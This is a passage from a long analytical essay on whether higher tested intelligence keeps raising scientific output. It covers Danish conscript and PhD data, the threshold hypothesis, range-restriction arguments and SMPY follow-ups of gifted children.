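Denmark tests its conscripts at about 18 with Børge Prien's Prøve, which has letter matrices, verbal analogies, number series and geometric figures. The test covers more kinds of reasoning than the visuospatial score in the main Finnish analysis. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) matched the scores of about 500,000 men tested since 1995 to education registers, fathers' incomes and European patents.

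Their clearest results are for PhD enrolment. Almost no one in the lowest percentile of IQ ever enrols, compared with about 0.5% of men in the median percentile and 6% to 7% in the top one. Here the curve gets steeper in SDs as well as in percentiles. The lowest and highest percentiles are each about 2.7 SDs from the median on a normal curve, but the enrolment rate rises about 12 times as much between the median and the top as between the bottom and the median. The propensity model used for Finland fits all three points with a correlation of about 0.37, so the Danish curve also does not require any extra effect of very high ability.

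A man's IQ and his father's income each predict doctoral study when the other is held constant, and the correlation between the two is only 0.18. Among men in the top 1% of IQ whose fathers are in the richest 5%, about 10% enrol in a doctorate. Akcigit and colleagues attribute this low rate to a preference for other work.

About 9.8% of PhD graduates have a patent, compared with 0.7% of college graduates. PhD graduates are about 30 times as likely to have one as people who never went to college. Because the most able men often take doctorates, PhD graduates alone would account for about six inventors per 1,000 men in the top percentile of ability and 0.5 per 1,000 at the median, even if ability made no difference among people with PhDs. Ability does seem to make some difference, since Akcigit and colleagues find that higher scorers are more likely to patent than lower scorers with the same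 education.

### What happened when Denmark doubled its PhD intake

From 2002 the Danish government pushed universities to admit more doctoral students, and the yearly intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 in ten years. Over the same period, the average student's IQ fell by about six percentile points from about the 83rd percentile. The larger cohorts produced more patents in total but fewer per person.

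Akcigit and colleagues connect the two declines, arguing that the additional students were less talented and therefore less productive. This is the closest the Danish data come to showing that ability affects trained researchers' output, but lower ability probably explains only a small part of the fall in patents per person. A drop from the 83rd to the 77th percentile is about 0.2 SDs. If inventing rose with ability as it does among Finnish men with advanced science degrees, that drop would reduce the share of inventors by about 3%. Supervisors and laboratories also had to serve twice as many students, and the graduates then competed for a limited number of research jobs. Patent counts are also a poor guide to quality.

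The larger claims about the quality of research come from an economic model. In it, a researcher with talent z and laboratory equipment a produces ideas according to

q = φz^η a^(1−η)

where φ is how productive research is in general and η is the weight of talent relative to equipment. The best-fitting η is 0.72, which the paper describes as talent accounting for about 70% of idea output. This is a division between people and equipment. It does not mean that talent explains 70% of the differences between researchers. More talented researchers buy proportionately more equipment, so output ends up proportional to z.

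Returns to talent are therefore constant by assumption, so the returns to IQ depend on how z relates to IQ. Akcigit and colleagues rank people by IQ and assume that talent follows a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the share of people with talent above z is z^(−θ). With their θ of 2.217, someone at the 99th percentile of IQ would produce about 5.8 times as much as the median person if both did research, and someone at the 99.9th would produce about 16 times as much. Each additional SD of IQ would therefore add much more output than the one before.

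The researchers calculated θ from the incomes of Danish PhD graduates, without using test scores or patents. For a Pareto distribution, the SD divided by the mean is 1/√(θ(θ − 2)), and they set this equal to 1.44, the ratio they observed for those incomes. In effect, they attribute the whole spread of PhD incomes to talent, although luck, field and a move into management also affect pay. On this scale, the fall in the average student's IQ after 2002 would mean a fall of about 13% in average talent. This is much more than the Finnish figures suggest, though those count inventors and don't measure the value of their work.

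The model does correctly predict that average IQ would fall by about six percentile points. But it treats the top of the ability range crudely. In the model, universities admit only people above a cutoff at about the 66th percentile, and everyone above it has the same chance of enrolling, about 3%. In the real data, the enrolment rate in the top percentile is about twice that. The model may still be useful for its intended purpose of comparing education policies, but it is weak evidence about returns to ability among the very able.

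### Comparing the three countries

The tests, ages and outcomes differ too much to compare the three curves directly. Converting each curve into a correlation between test score and underlying propensity at least removes the effect of how common the outcome is.

| | Finland | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Visuospatial reasoning | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
| Age at test | About 20 | About 8 | About 18 |
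| People | Male conscripts | New York City public-school pupils | Male conscripts |
| Outcome | Inventing | Inventing | Enrolling in a PhD |
| Share with the outcome | 1.35% | About 0.1% | About 1% |
| Correlation of score with propensity | 0.32 | At most about 0.3 | About 0.37 |

The correlations are fairly similar, and all three curves bend upward when plotted in SDs over the whole range of ability. The Danish figure might be higher because universities select doctoral students partly on examination results, which reasoning tests predict well, while nobody has to pass an examination to get a patent. The American figure might be lower because of the children's age at the test, or because many of the future inventors had not yet patented anything.

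These data cannot show whether the curve is steeper near the top in one country than in another. The American mathematics test may reach its ceiling at a lower level of ability than the military tests do, which would change only the top end of the curve. The New York data also leave out children at private schools, many of whom come from the rich families whose children invent most. Unlike the main Finnish and American results, the Danish curve separates the top 1% from the rest, but it shows who begins a research career, not what they produce.

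## Test scores among people who are already scientists

In national registers, high scorers are more likely to become inventors and doctoral students. Among people who are already scientists, test scores are a much weaker predictor of who will do the best work, and some researchers have found no link. These findings are the main evidence for the threshold hypothesis.

Psychologists usually credit the hypothesis to J. P. Guilford, who studied creativity in the 1950s and 1960s. He was interested in divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Psychologists test it by, for example, asking people to list unusual uses for a brick. One version of the hypothesis, described in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, is that intelligence stops raising scores on such tests above an IQ of about 120. The other version is about real achievement, such as discoveries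 and patents. Evidence for one version is weak evidence for the other, since someone can score well on these tests and never invent anything. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a 2021 review, reports that some scholars suggest the relationship turns negative at high levels of ability.

Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that the hypothesis came from a misreading of earlier psychologists, who had called intelligence necessary but not sufficient for creativity. This means that low scorers are rarely creative, while high scorers may or may not be. The points on a graph of creativity against IQ would fill a triangle, and average creativity could rise across the whole IQ range without any change in the trend at 120.

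### Eminent scientists and historical geniuses

Around 1950 the American psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent biologists, physicists and social scientists. She found them through the membership lists of scholarly bodies and the advice of experts in each field. Ordinary IQ tests were too easy for them, so Roe put together three short tests from difficult questions supplied by the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT. To convert the scores into IQs, she gave the same tests to doctoral students at Columbia University's Teachers College who had also taken standard IQ tests.

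| Test | Lowest IQ | Median IQ | Highest IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical (without the physicists) | 128 | 154 | 194 |

All 64 scientists scored above 120 on every test they took. The few physicists who tried the mathematical test solved nearly every problem, so the other physicists did not take it. The verbal test was also too easy for some of the scientists.

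The highest figures are hard to take literally. On a normal curve, only one person in about 185,000 has an IQ above 166, which would have been roughly 540 adults in the United States in 1950. If the figures were accurate, half of Roe's scientists would have been among them. To convert marks to IQs, Roe extrapolated far beyond the range in which she could compare the students' marks with their IQs, which probably inflated the highest results.

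People sometimes cite Roe's results as evidence against a threshold. They argue that if ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 120 or 130, eminent scientists would score about the same as other scientists. Checking this requires ordinary scientists' scores on the same tests, which Roe did not have. A common estimate of the average IQ of people with science PhDs is 130, and *Invisible Geniuses*, by Agarwal and Gaule, mentions reports of about 140 for physicists. Roe's group scored well above both figures on the verbal and mathematical tests but not on the spatial one, although the older scientists tended to do worse on that test and might have scored higher when young. Her data are therefore only weak evidence that eminent scientists are more able than their colleagues.

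Scores also differed by field. The median theoretical physicist scored 64 on the verbal test and the median experimental physicist 47. The median biologist solved about 17 of the 30 mathematical problems, and the median anthropologist about nine. If there is a minimum level of ability for outstanding work, it probably differs between fields and between kinds of ability.

John Gibson and Phyllis Light gave IQ tests to scientists at Cambridge and concluded in 1967 that IQ seems unrelated to success above a threshold that varies by discipline. R. E. Rawles, who quotes this finding in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, points out that the sample was 131 people, not the 148 given in a later paper, and that the social scientists among them were ten men from one faculty. If the true correlation between IQ and success in such a group were 0.225, a study of 131 people would have about a one in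 four chance of not finding a statistically significant correlation. That chance would be much higher for the samples from single disciplines. These people had also all done well enough to work at Cambridge, so they differed less in success than scientists in general.

In 1926 Catharine Cox, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated IQs for 301 of the most eminent people in history from biographical records of what they had read, written and done when young. Her estimates had a correlation of 0.25 with an existing ranking of eminence, which fell to 0.16 when she adjusted for the quality of the records. This adjustment matters because biographers collect more stories about the childhoods of very famous people, and a sparse record gives little reason to estimate a high IQ. Cox's estimates are judgements based on documents, so they cannot establish the shape of the relationship between IQ and eminence.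 They do agree with the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who argued in his essay *Giftedness and Genius* that high intelligence is common at every level of genius but does not distinguish between the levels.

### Admission tests and later research

Better evidence comes from tests that people took before their careers began. Many American universities have used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) to select postgraduate students. It has verbal and quantitative sections, and applicants could also take an Advanced Test of knowledge in their own subject. *Admissions Test Scores as Predictors of Career Achievement in Psychology* (Schrader, 1978), a report for the board responsible for the GRE, reviewed earlier attempts to link such scores to scientific achievement.

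The most informative study is by Harmon (1959), who obtained ratings of the scientific achievement of 355 people who had taken tests as candidates for fellowships in 1948. Quantitative and Advanced Test scores correlated with the ratings at 0.21 to 0.28, both in the whole group and among the 219 who had won fellowships. Verbal scores did not correlate significantly. Among the 136 unsuccessful candidates, all the correlations were very low. This difference between winners and unsuccessful candidates may be partly chance, because the difference between a correlation of 0.25 and one of zero is only about twice its standard error in groups of this size.

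Other researchers disagree about whether there is any link. Marston found in 1971 that GRE scores did not predict how productive psychologists would be, and Clark and Centra found little relationship in 1978. In several studies of mathematicians, architects and scientists, the people their peers rated most highly did not have higher test scores than the rest. But Creager, who studied applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships in the 1960s, found small but statistically significant correlations between applicants' GRE scores and how often other scientists cited their work. In Taylor's 1963 study of research scientists, ratings of their creativity and productivity were related to scores on a test of mechanical comprehension but not significantly related to scores on a difficult verbal test.

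Schrader then did his own study, starting with 979 people who had received doctorates in psychology in 1963–64. He removed, among others, clinicians who did not work at universities and people who had taken a long time over their doctorates. This left 428, and he found old test scores for 215 of them. He measured achievement by counting citations of their work between 1972 and 1975. The counts were very uneven, with 17% of the psychologists receiving no citations and 5% receiving 200 or more.

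Among the 150 psychologists with GRE scores, the Advanced Test correlated with citations at 0.41 (95% confidence interval about 0.27 to 0.54). This is a strong correlation for such a similar group, and Schrader suggests the Advanced Test may be more closely related to later careers than aptitude tests are. But the Advanced Test measures how much psychology a student has learned, which depends on interest and hard work as well as reasoning. The correlation is therefore better evidence that admission tests can predict research than that cognitive ability can.

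Critics of the GRE explain the null results by arguing that research requires different skills from the test. Someone who is good at completing number series may be poor at thinking of a hypothesis or designing an experiment to test it. This is probably part of the explanation, and the test's low ceiling may be another part. The men in one sample from leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences had an average quantitative score of 750 out of 800. The main statistical replies to the critics, however, concern how people are selected into these samples.

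### Meta-analyses of creative achievement

In a 2021 meta-analysis, *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues combined 117 correlations between intelligence test scores and creative achievement from 30 studies with 21,748 participants. The average correlation was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.19), almost the same as the 0.17 in an earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies.

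| Kind of creative achievement | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Science, engineering and architecture | 0.19 |
| Total across fields | 0.16 |
| Arts | 0.09 |
| Everyday creativity, such as cooking and humour | 0.06 |

The earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.06 for science, so the figure of 0.19 is less certain than the overall average. Measurement error also lowers all these correlations. Where researchers reported the reliability of their measures, it averaged 0.75 for both intelligence and achievement, and correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.16 to about 0.21.

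Few of the participants were established scientists. The participants' average age was 27, before most scientists have done their best work. Twenty of the 30 studies used a questionnaire that gives people points for each step from no training in a field up to published work and awards, and most people score low on it. The average correlation therefore mostly reflects differences among young adults with modest achievements. People with high test scores could still be much more likely to reach rare achievements, as in the Finnish patent data.

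Karwowski and colleagues could not test for a threshold because that requires each person's scores, and they used a single correlation from each study. They also left out studies of gifted students, the people most useful for such a test.

Most researchers who have looked for a threshold above which intelligence is no longer related to creativity have used tests of creativity, and their results conflict. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, a study of Chinese children, reviews some of this research. In one study, intelligence and creativity were correlated among people of average intelligence but not in a gifted sample. Another compared 338 gifted children with 220 others and found a threshold for only a few of the possible pairs of abilities. In a third, divergent thinking was clearly related to school achievement scores among high-ability pupils, which contradicts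 the threshold hypothesis.

Weiss and colleagues think poor methods caused most of this disagreement, and they used three methods that keep intelligence as a continuous scale. First, they checked whether the spread of creativity scores changes as intelligence rises, as the triangle predicts. Second, they fitted two straight lines that could meet at a bend. Third, they estimated the relationship between intelligence and creativity separately at many points along the scale. They found no threshold in either sample.

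There is better support for the idea that high creativity requires some minimum of intelligence. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026) describes support from necessary condition analysis, which involves checking whether the corner of a graph for people with low intelligence and high creativity is empty. That corner can be empty partly because low scorers and very creative people are both rare. Even if there is a real minimum, we would still not know how intelligence relates to creativity far above it.

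This evidence does not settle the version about real achievement. Intelligence correlates at about 0.4 with creative abilities after correction for measurement error, roughly twice its correlation with creative achievement, so the answer may well differ between the two versions. The evidence on creativity tests is still relevant because such tests predict some later achievement. *The Road to Creative Achievement* describes a reanalysis of data collected by the psychologist E. Paul Torrance. Childhood creativity scores were the best predictor of achievements up to 20 years later, and adding intelligence improved the prediction.

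### Range restriction

Scientists have passed many examinations, so their abilities differ much less than those of the whole population. This lowers the correlation between ability and output even if every IQ point is as valuable to a scientist as to anyone else. If r is the correlation in the full population, and u is the SD of ability in the selected group divided by the SD in the population, the correlation within the group is

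r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

On a normal curve, people with IQs above 120 have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is 0.4 times the population's 15. If IQ and inventive output correlate at 0.5 in the population, the correlation within this group is (0.5 × 0.4)/√(1 − 0.21), or about 0.225, less than half as large.

The formula assumes that a straight line relates ability to output and that other influences vary equally at every level of ability. When ability and output are measured in population SDs, ability contributes r² to the variance (the square of the SD) of output, and everything else contributes 1 − r². In the example, these are 0.25 and 0.75. Selection reduces ability's contribution to r²u², or 0.04, but leaves the other 0.75 unchanged. Ability then accounts for about 5% of the variance in output instead of 25%, although an extra IQ point still adds as much output as before.

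Range restriction can also create the appearance of a threshold. People with IQs below 120 have an SD of nearly 13 points, so the same straight line would give a correlation of about 0.44 among them and 0.225 among people above 120. The correlation would fall by about half at the supposed threshold even though the slope stays the same. This could explain the null result in the gifted sample, but not the results of studies that divided people at the average, because the two halves of a normal curve have equal spreads. Comparing slopes, as Weiss and colleagues did with their two straight lines, avoids the problem.

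A weak correlation also takes a larger sample to detect. A researcher needs about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 150 for a correlation of 0.225. Roe's sample, Gibson and Light's sample, and Harmon's group of unsuccessful candidates were all smaller than that.

Defenders of admission tests can use the formula in reverse to estimate what the correlation would be without selection. If the spread of ability among Harmon's candidates was 0.4 of the population's, his correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 correspond to about 0.47 to 0.59 in the whole population. But these corrected figures estimate the correlation if everyone became a scientist, and they assume that the same straight-line relationship holds at every level of ability. The threshold hypothesis contradicts that assumption, so the correction cannot refute the hypothesis. Range restriction alone also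 cannot reduce a positive correlation to zero or make it negative.

### Selection on several traits

Universities admit people for several reasons, and this can hide a real link between test scores and inventive output. An applicant with a mediocre score needs another strength to get in, such as excellent references or a record of finishing difficult projects. Among those admitted, people with lower scores therefore tend to be stronger in other ways.

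Suppose that applicants receive 1, 2 or 3 marks for a test and 1, 2 or 3 for drive, and that all nine combinations are equally common. A university admits everyone with a total of at least 4. Admitted students with 1 on the test must therefore have 3 for drive, while those with 3 on the test may have any mark for drive. Output equals the test mark plus one, two or three times the drive mark. The table gives the average output of the admitted students.

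| Test mark | Average drive | Output if drive counts once | If drive counts twice | If drive counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In all three cases, one more test mark would raise any student's output by one. Among the students the university admitted, however, the apparent gain is a half, zero or minus a half. In the middle case, a researcher would find no relationship between test scores and output and might conclude that ability no longer affected output.

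The link vanishes in this example because the university gives too much weight to the test, counting the two marks equally although drive contributes twice as much to output. A flat result may thus mean that a university relies too heavily on test scores, which would be a good reason to change its admissions policy but not to think that ability is useless. Less overweighting is needed to hide the link when selection is stricter.

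This is a plausible explanation for some of the null results on the GRE, since admissions committees see references and grades as well as scores, but confirming it would require measuring the other traits or following the rejected applicants too. Harmon followed unsuccessful candidates as well, and the correlation in his whole group was still only 0.21 to 0.28. But everyone in that group had already chosen science and done well enough to apply for a fellowship, so the group was itself selected.

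Selection continues after admission. Students leave research when they lose interest or cannot find a job, and those who remain despite modest ability probably have unusual persistence or good supervisors. Studies of established scientists, such as Roe's and Gibson and Light's, include only people who got through all these stages.

### Picking better researchers and making researchers better

The weak correlations limit how well a test can pick the best people from an already selected group. With a correlation of 0.225, the higher scorer of two scientists will be the more productive about 57 times in 100, only slightly better than chance. Even with Schrader's correlation of 0.41, the figure is only about 63. A laboratory choosing between qualified candidates should therefore pay more attention to their previous research than to small differences in their test scores.

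Correlations between test scores and output among scientists are much less informative about what would happen if the same scientists became abler. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a gain of 15 IQ points raises output by half of the population's SD, whether or not the person is a scientist. In a group of scientists whose IQs have an SD of 6 points, 15 points is 2.5 SDs, more than the difference between most pairs of colleagues. A trait can be nearly useless for ranking the members of a group and still have a large effect if everyone in the group gains a lot of it. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, so height is a poor guide to which of them score the most points, but a team whose players were all 15 cm shorter would do badly.

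The example assumes that ability causes output along a straight line, which a correlation among scientists cannot confirm. Scores and output would also show little correlation if the benefit of ability leveled off above 120, or if scientists were strongly selected on other traits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to choose people by their scores before universities and employers have selected them. Lubinski and Benbow did this with 13-year-olds and found no threshold.

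## Mathematically gifted children followed into adulthood

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began following 1,528 high-scoring children around 1920. As Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) point out, his cut-off was just below an IQ of 140, and few of the children were far above it. None of them won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team tested as boys and rejected because their scores were too low, later won the prize for physics.

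Nobel Prizes are too rare for this story to prove much, though people who doubt that IQ matters in science like to cite it. Suppose that one American in a million of that generation won a science Nobel, and that every winner came from the top 1% in ability. A child in the top 1% would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, and a group of 1,528 such children would have an 86% chance of including no winner. The choice of test may better explain the two rejections. Terman used the Stanford-Binet, which relies heavily on words, so a boy with exceptional spatial ability could miss the cut-off.

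The children in Terman's study also came from homes about one SD above average in socioeconomic status, according to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023), which makes it hard to separate the effects of ability from those of money. Terman wrote letters of recommendation for many of them, which compromised his data on their later achievements, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gifts that keep on giving*.

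### A college test for 12-year-olds

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. Most of his recruits first had to score in the top 3% on an ordinary school achievement test. They then took the SAT four or five years early. Lubinski and Benbow explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that the test measured the recruits' reasoning more than it does for older students, because few of them had formally studied algebra. The recruits' scores were spread as widely as those of ordinary high-school students.

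| Cohort | People | Recruited | How they qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | SAT mathematics 390 or verbal 370 (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | Mathematics 500 or verbal 430 (top 1 in 200) |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | Mathematics 700 or verbal 630 (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | Top 3% on part of a school achievement test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | Graduate students at leading science, engineering and mathematics departments |

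Either score was enough to qualify, so despite the study's name, some members are much better with words than with numbers. The first three cohorts also overrepresent extreme scorers. Of their 3,467 members, 501 are in the top 1 in 10,000, whereas a random sample of that size from the top 1% would include about 35.

Lubinski and Kell, in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts*, put the top 1% at IQs from 137 to over 200. The lower figure fits an older convention that sets the SD at 16 points. With an SD of 15, the top 1% starts at 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at 156. The upper figure of 200 means little, since on a normal curve fewer than one person in 70 billion would reach it. The gap between 135 and 156 is 1.4 SDs, as large as the gap between an average IQ and 121, and ordinary school tests detect almost none of the variation in that range.

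### Quarters of the top 1%

The SMPY researchers divided 2,329 participants from the top 1% into quarters by their combined SAT score at 13 and compared their accomplishments more than 25 years later. This analysis was meant to meet Lubinski and Benbow's four conditions for a fair test of the threshold hypothesis: a high ceiling, a large sample, rare outcomes and a long wait. The odds of holding a patent were 3.0 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom one. The odds were 5.0 times as high for publishing in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), 3.6 times as high for earning a doctorate, and at least twice as high for a literary publication or an income in the top 5%.

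Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter already had an IQ well above 120. If ability stopped mattering above that level, all these odds ratios would be close to 1. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold and that "more ability is better", and their evidence for the first claim is strong.

The shape of the rise is harder to establish. The average SAT scores in the four quarters were 858, 966, 1,056 and 1,231, so the top quarter is 175 points above the third, while the gaps between the lower quarters are only 108 and 90 points. A graph that spaces the quarters evenly would turn sharply upward at the end even if each additional SAT point went with the same increase in the outcome.

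The odds ratios compare only the top and bottom quarters, but the patent rates in all four can be estimated. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a study of 2,409 SMPY adults, and Lubinski and Kell count 176 patent holders among them, or 7.3%. If the 2,329 people in the quarters patented at about that rate, an odds ratio of 3.0 implies a rate of about 4% in the bottom quarter and 11% or 12% in the top. The table gives the estimated rates for two possible curves across the four quarters.

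| Quarter | Average SAT score | Patent holders if each point adds the same share | Patent holders if each point multiplies the odds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 858 | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Second | 966 | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Third | 1,056 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Top | 1,231 | 11.4% | 11.9% |

If each extra point of score raises the patenting rate by the same amount, every 100 points add 2.0 percentage points. If each point multiplies the odds equally, 100 points add 1.4 percentage points at first, then 1.8, then 2.5. The two curves never differ by more than about half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of each quarter's rate (about one percentage point, with some 580 people per quarter). A curve that flattened slightly would fit too. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because these rates imply only about 25 patent holders in the bottom quarter and 70 in the top, which gives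 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.8. The comparison is good evidence that patenting keeps rising with score within the top 1%, but it can't show whether the gain per point grows or shrinks.

Proportional returns are easier to compare with those in Finland. The average person in the top quarter would be only about 1.6 SDs above the average person in the bottom quarter, even if everyone in the top quarter came from the top 1 in 10,000. An odds ratio of 3.0 between the two quarters therefore means that each SD multiplies the odds of holding a patent by about 2 or more. Among Finnish conscripts, each SD multiplied the chance of inventing by about 1.7 near the top. So there is no sign that proportional returns decline within the top 1%, although the SAT may predict patents better than the Finnish pattern puzzles do.

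### People with the same degree

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) compared people whose highest degree was at the same level, to test whether high scorers patent more only because they get more education. Of the 1,586 participants, all from the top 1%, 580 had a bachelor's degree, 472 a master's and 534 a doctorate. At each level, people with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Most of the odds ratios for patents, again comparing the top quarter with the bottom, were between about 3.6 and 6.

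A referee for the journal suspected another explanation, that teachers might have seen participants' SAT scores and given the highest scorers special opportunities, which then got them into better graduate schools. In response, the researchers separated the 240 people who had attended a top-15 graduate school from the 766 who had gone elsewhere. According to Lubinski and Kell, early scores predicted patents and STEM publications in both groups, with odds ratios of at least 3.5.

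These estimates are imprecise because each quarter of the 240 people contains only 60. If 3 of the 60 lowest scorers and 13 of the 60 highest held patents, the odds ratio would be 5.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to about 20. The SAT was also becoming too easy for this group. The top quarter of those who went to the best graduate schools had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics at age 13.

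The comparisons also control for the level of the degree but not its subject. SMPY's researchers usually count medical and law degrees as doctorates, and lawyers rarely patent anything. If people with higher mathematics scores more often choose engineering over law, they will patent more than others with the same level of degree, even if ability makes no difference among engineers. This may be why SMPY's results look so much stronger than the Finnish ones. Among Finnish men with advanced degrees in science or engineering, going from the middle of the ability range to the top 5% raised the chance of inventing by only about a quarter.

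Holding education constant can also hide some of the effect of ability, as it did in Finland. The results by degree support the claim that early ability matters beyond the credentials it helps people earn. But because there are biases in both directions, these results don't reliably show how much early ability matters among trained researchers in one field.

### The top 1 in 10,000

SMPY's third cohort is the ablest sizeable group followed in any of the studies so far. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel (2016) looked at 259 equally high scorers from Duke University's Talent Identification Program to see whether the cohort's record was a fluke. Lubinski and Benbow compared the two groups at about age 38 for SMPY and 40 for Duke.

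| Accomplishment | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one National Science Foundation grant | 6% | 4% |

About 1% of American adults hold a patent. The Duke sample confirms that people with such scores patent at many times that rate, but the difference between 15% and 9% shows that the exact rate is uncertain. The two percentages correspond to about 48 and 23 patent holders, and the gap is only about twice its standard error.

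Comparing these groups with all adults exaggerates the effect of ability differences at the very top, because most adults never work in research. A better comparison is with a less exceptional SMPY group, 563 people from the top 1% who had also taken tests of spatial ability. Of these, 33 had patents but no academic publications by age 48, and 32 had both, so 65 people (11.5%) held patents, close to the rates in the top 1 in 10,000. But people in the most able groups were eight to ten years younger when the researchers counted their patents, and some had qualified on verbal ability alone, so the true difference is probably larger.

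The propensity model that came close to the Finnish figures, with a correlation of 0.32, also fits here. If 1% of the population passes the cutoff for inventing, the model predicts that about 6% of the top 1% will hold patents, and about 13% of the top 1 in 10,000. The observed figures are 7.3% in the mixed SMPY sample, and 15% and 9% in the two most extreme groups. The tests, countries and ages differ, so some of this agreement must be luck. Still, a model with no plateau and no special advantage for the very able can account for results from the middle of the population up to the top 1 in 10,000.

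These rates record only whether someone has a patent. One member of the SMPY group, the mathematician Terence Tao, scored 800 on both parts of the SAT at 11 and won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31. In a count of people with at least one publication, he counts the same as someone who co-wrote one minor paper. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* reports that seven of the 320 people together received nearly $20 million in research grants, more than 77% of the group's total, and that one of them received $9 million. SMPY's main results could therefore miss a steep rise in the number or importance of discoveries at the highest levels of ability, if there is one.

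*‘SMPY’ directory*, an online list of the study's papers, includes a 2023 appeal for support for a follow-up at age 65, which the first cohort reaches between about 2024 and 2027. Most participants will have done most of their work by then, so researchers could compare whole careers. The list also includes a 2022 study of whether success harms people's well-being, but SMPY's main evidence on patents still comes from the earlier follow-ups.

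### Spatial ability and the kind of work people do

The 563 people with spatial scores are also the source of a widely cited finding about what the SAT leaves out. By the age of 48, 160 of them had published academic work or held a patent. The researchers sorted these people into four groups:

- 65 had published in STEM.
- 35 had published in biology or medicine.
- 27 had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences.
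- 33 had patents but no publications.

They then used discriminant analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores that best separates such groups. Mathematical and verbal scores from age 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work people produced. Adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. In a sample this small, an irrelevant extra score would add about two percentage points by chance on average, so the gain of 7.5 points is substantial.

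The people with patents had about the same spatial ability as those who had published in STEM, but lower mathematical and verbal scores. Choosing future inventors by SAT scores alone would therefore miss many of them. This may be why Terman's mainly verbal test missed two future physicists.

The analysis distinguishes inventors from historians and doctors, all of whom had already produced something, so the finding is about the direction of a career. Lubinski and Benbow also cite it in support of the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that spatial skill determines how far a person will go in science. The analysis doesn't show that, because it does not measure whether people with more spatial ability made more or better discoveries.

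### Volunteers and special schooling

SMPY tried to help its participants as well as study them. According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture bright children and improve their chances of changing the world, and within a year of founding the study he set up fast mathematics classes for the ablest of them. In *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel argues that this makes the study unusable as evidence against a plateau. In the top 1 in 10,000 group, 95% of participants skipped grades, took college courses early or otherwise sped up their schooling. Hoel suspects that higher scorers got more attention from the researchers and that their parents pushed harder for special treatment. If so, some of the difference between the quarters comes from schooling.

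Schooling seems to matter. *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) compared 363 SMPY members who had skipped a grade with 657 similar members who had not. The grade skippers were more likely to earn advanced STEM degrees and to publish in STEM. They may also have been more ambitious, which matching on recorded characteristics can't rule out, but early access to harder material plausibly helped.

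The effect of faster schooling would have to be very large to explain the difference in patents. If it doubled a child's chance of later holding a patent, and 90% of the top quarter received it but only half of the bottom quarter did, the top quarter's patent rate would be about 27% higher than the bottom quarter's. The estimated rate is nearly three times as high. Even if everyone in the top quarter had faster schooling and nobody in the bottom quarter did, that doubling would only make the top quarter's rate twice as high. Hoel is right that the data do not isolate the effect of ability, but special schooling alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

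Families also had to volunteer for an extra test, and most of the first cohort lived in or near Baltimore, so the children probably came from homes that cared about education. This inflates their advantage in any comparison with the general population. It distorts comparisons between quarters less because all the families volunteered, though the most enthusiastic families may also have had the highest-scoring children.

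*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) provides evidence about the effect of circumstances by comparing three American studies of people in roughly the top 1%.

| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, a national survey of high schools | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

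The rate for men hardly changed in half a century, while the rate for women rose about sixfold. The women's ability cannot have changed much, since all three studies chose people from about the same rank. But universities and employers had become more welcoming to women, and more women expected to have careers. A curve relating ability to output therefore describes a particular time and place, and in another the same ability can lead to much more or less output.

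### Top graduate students and the ablest children

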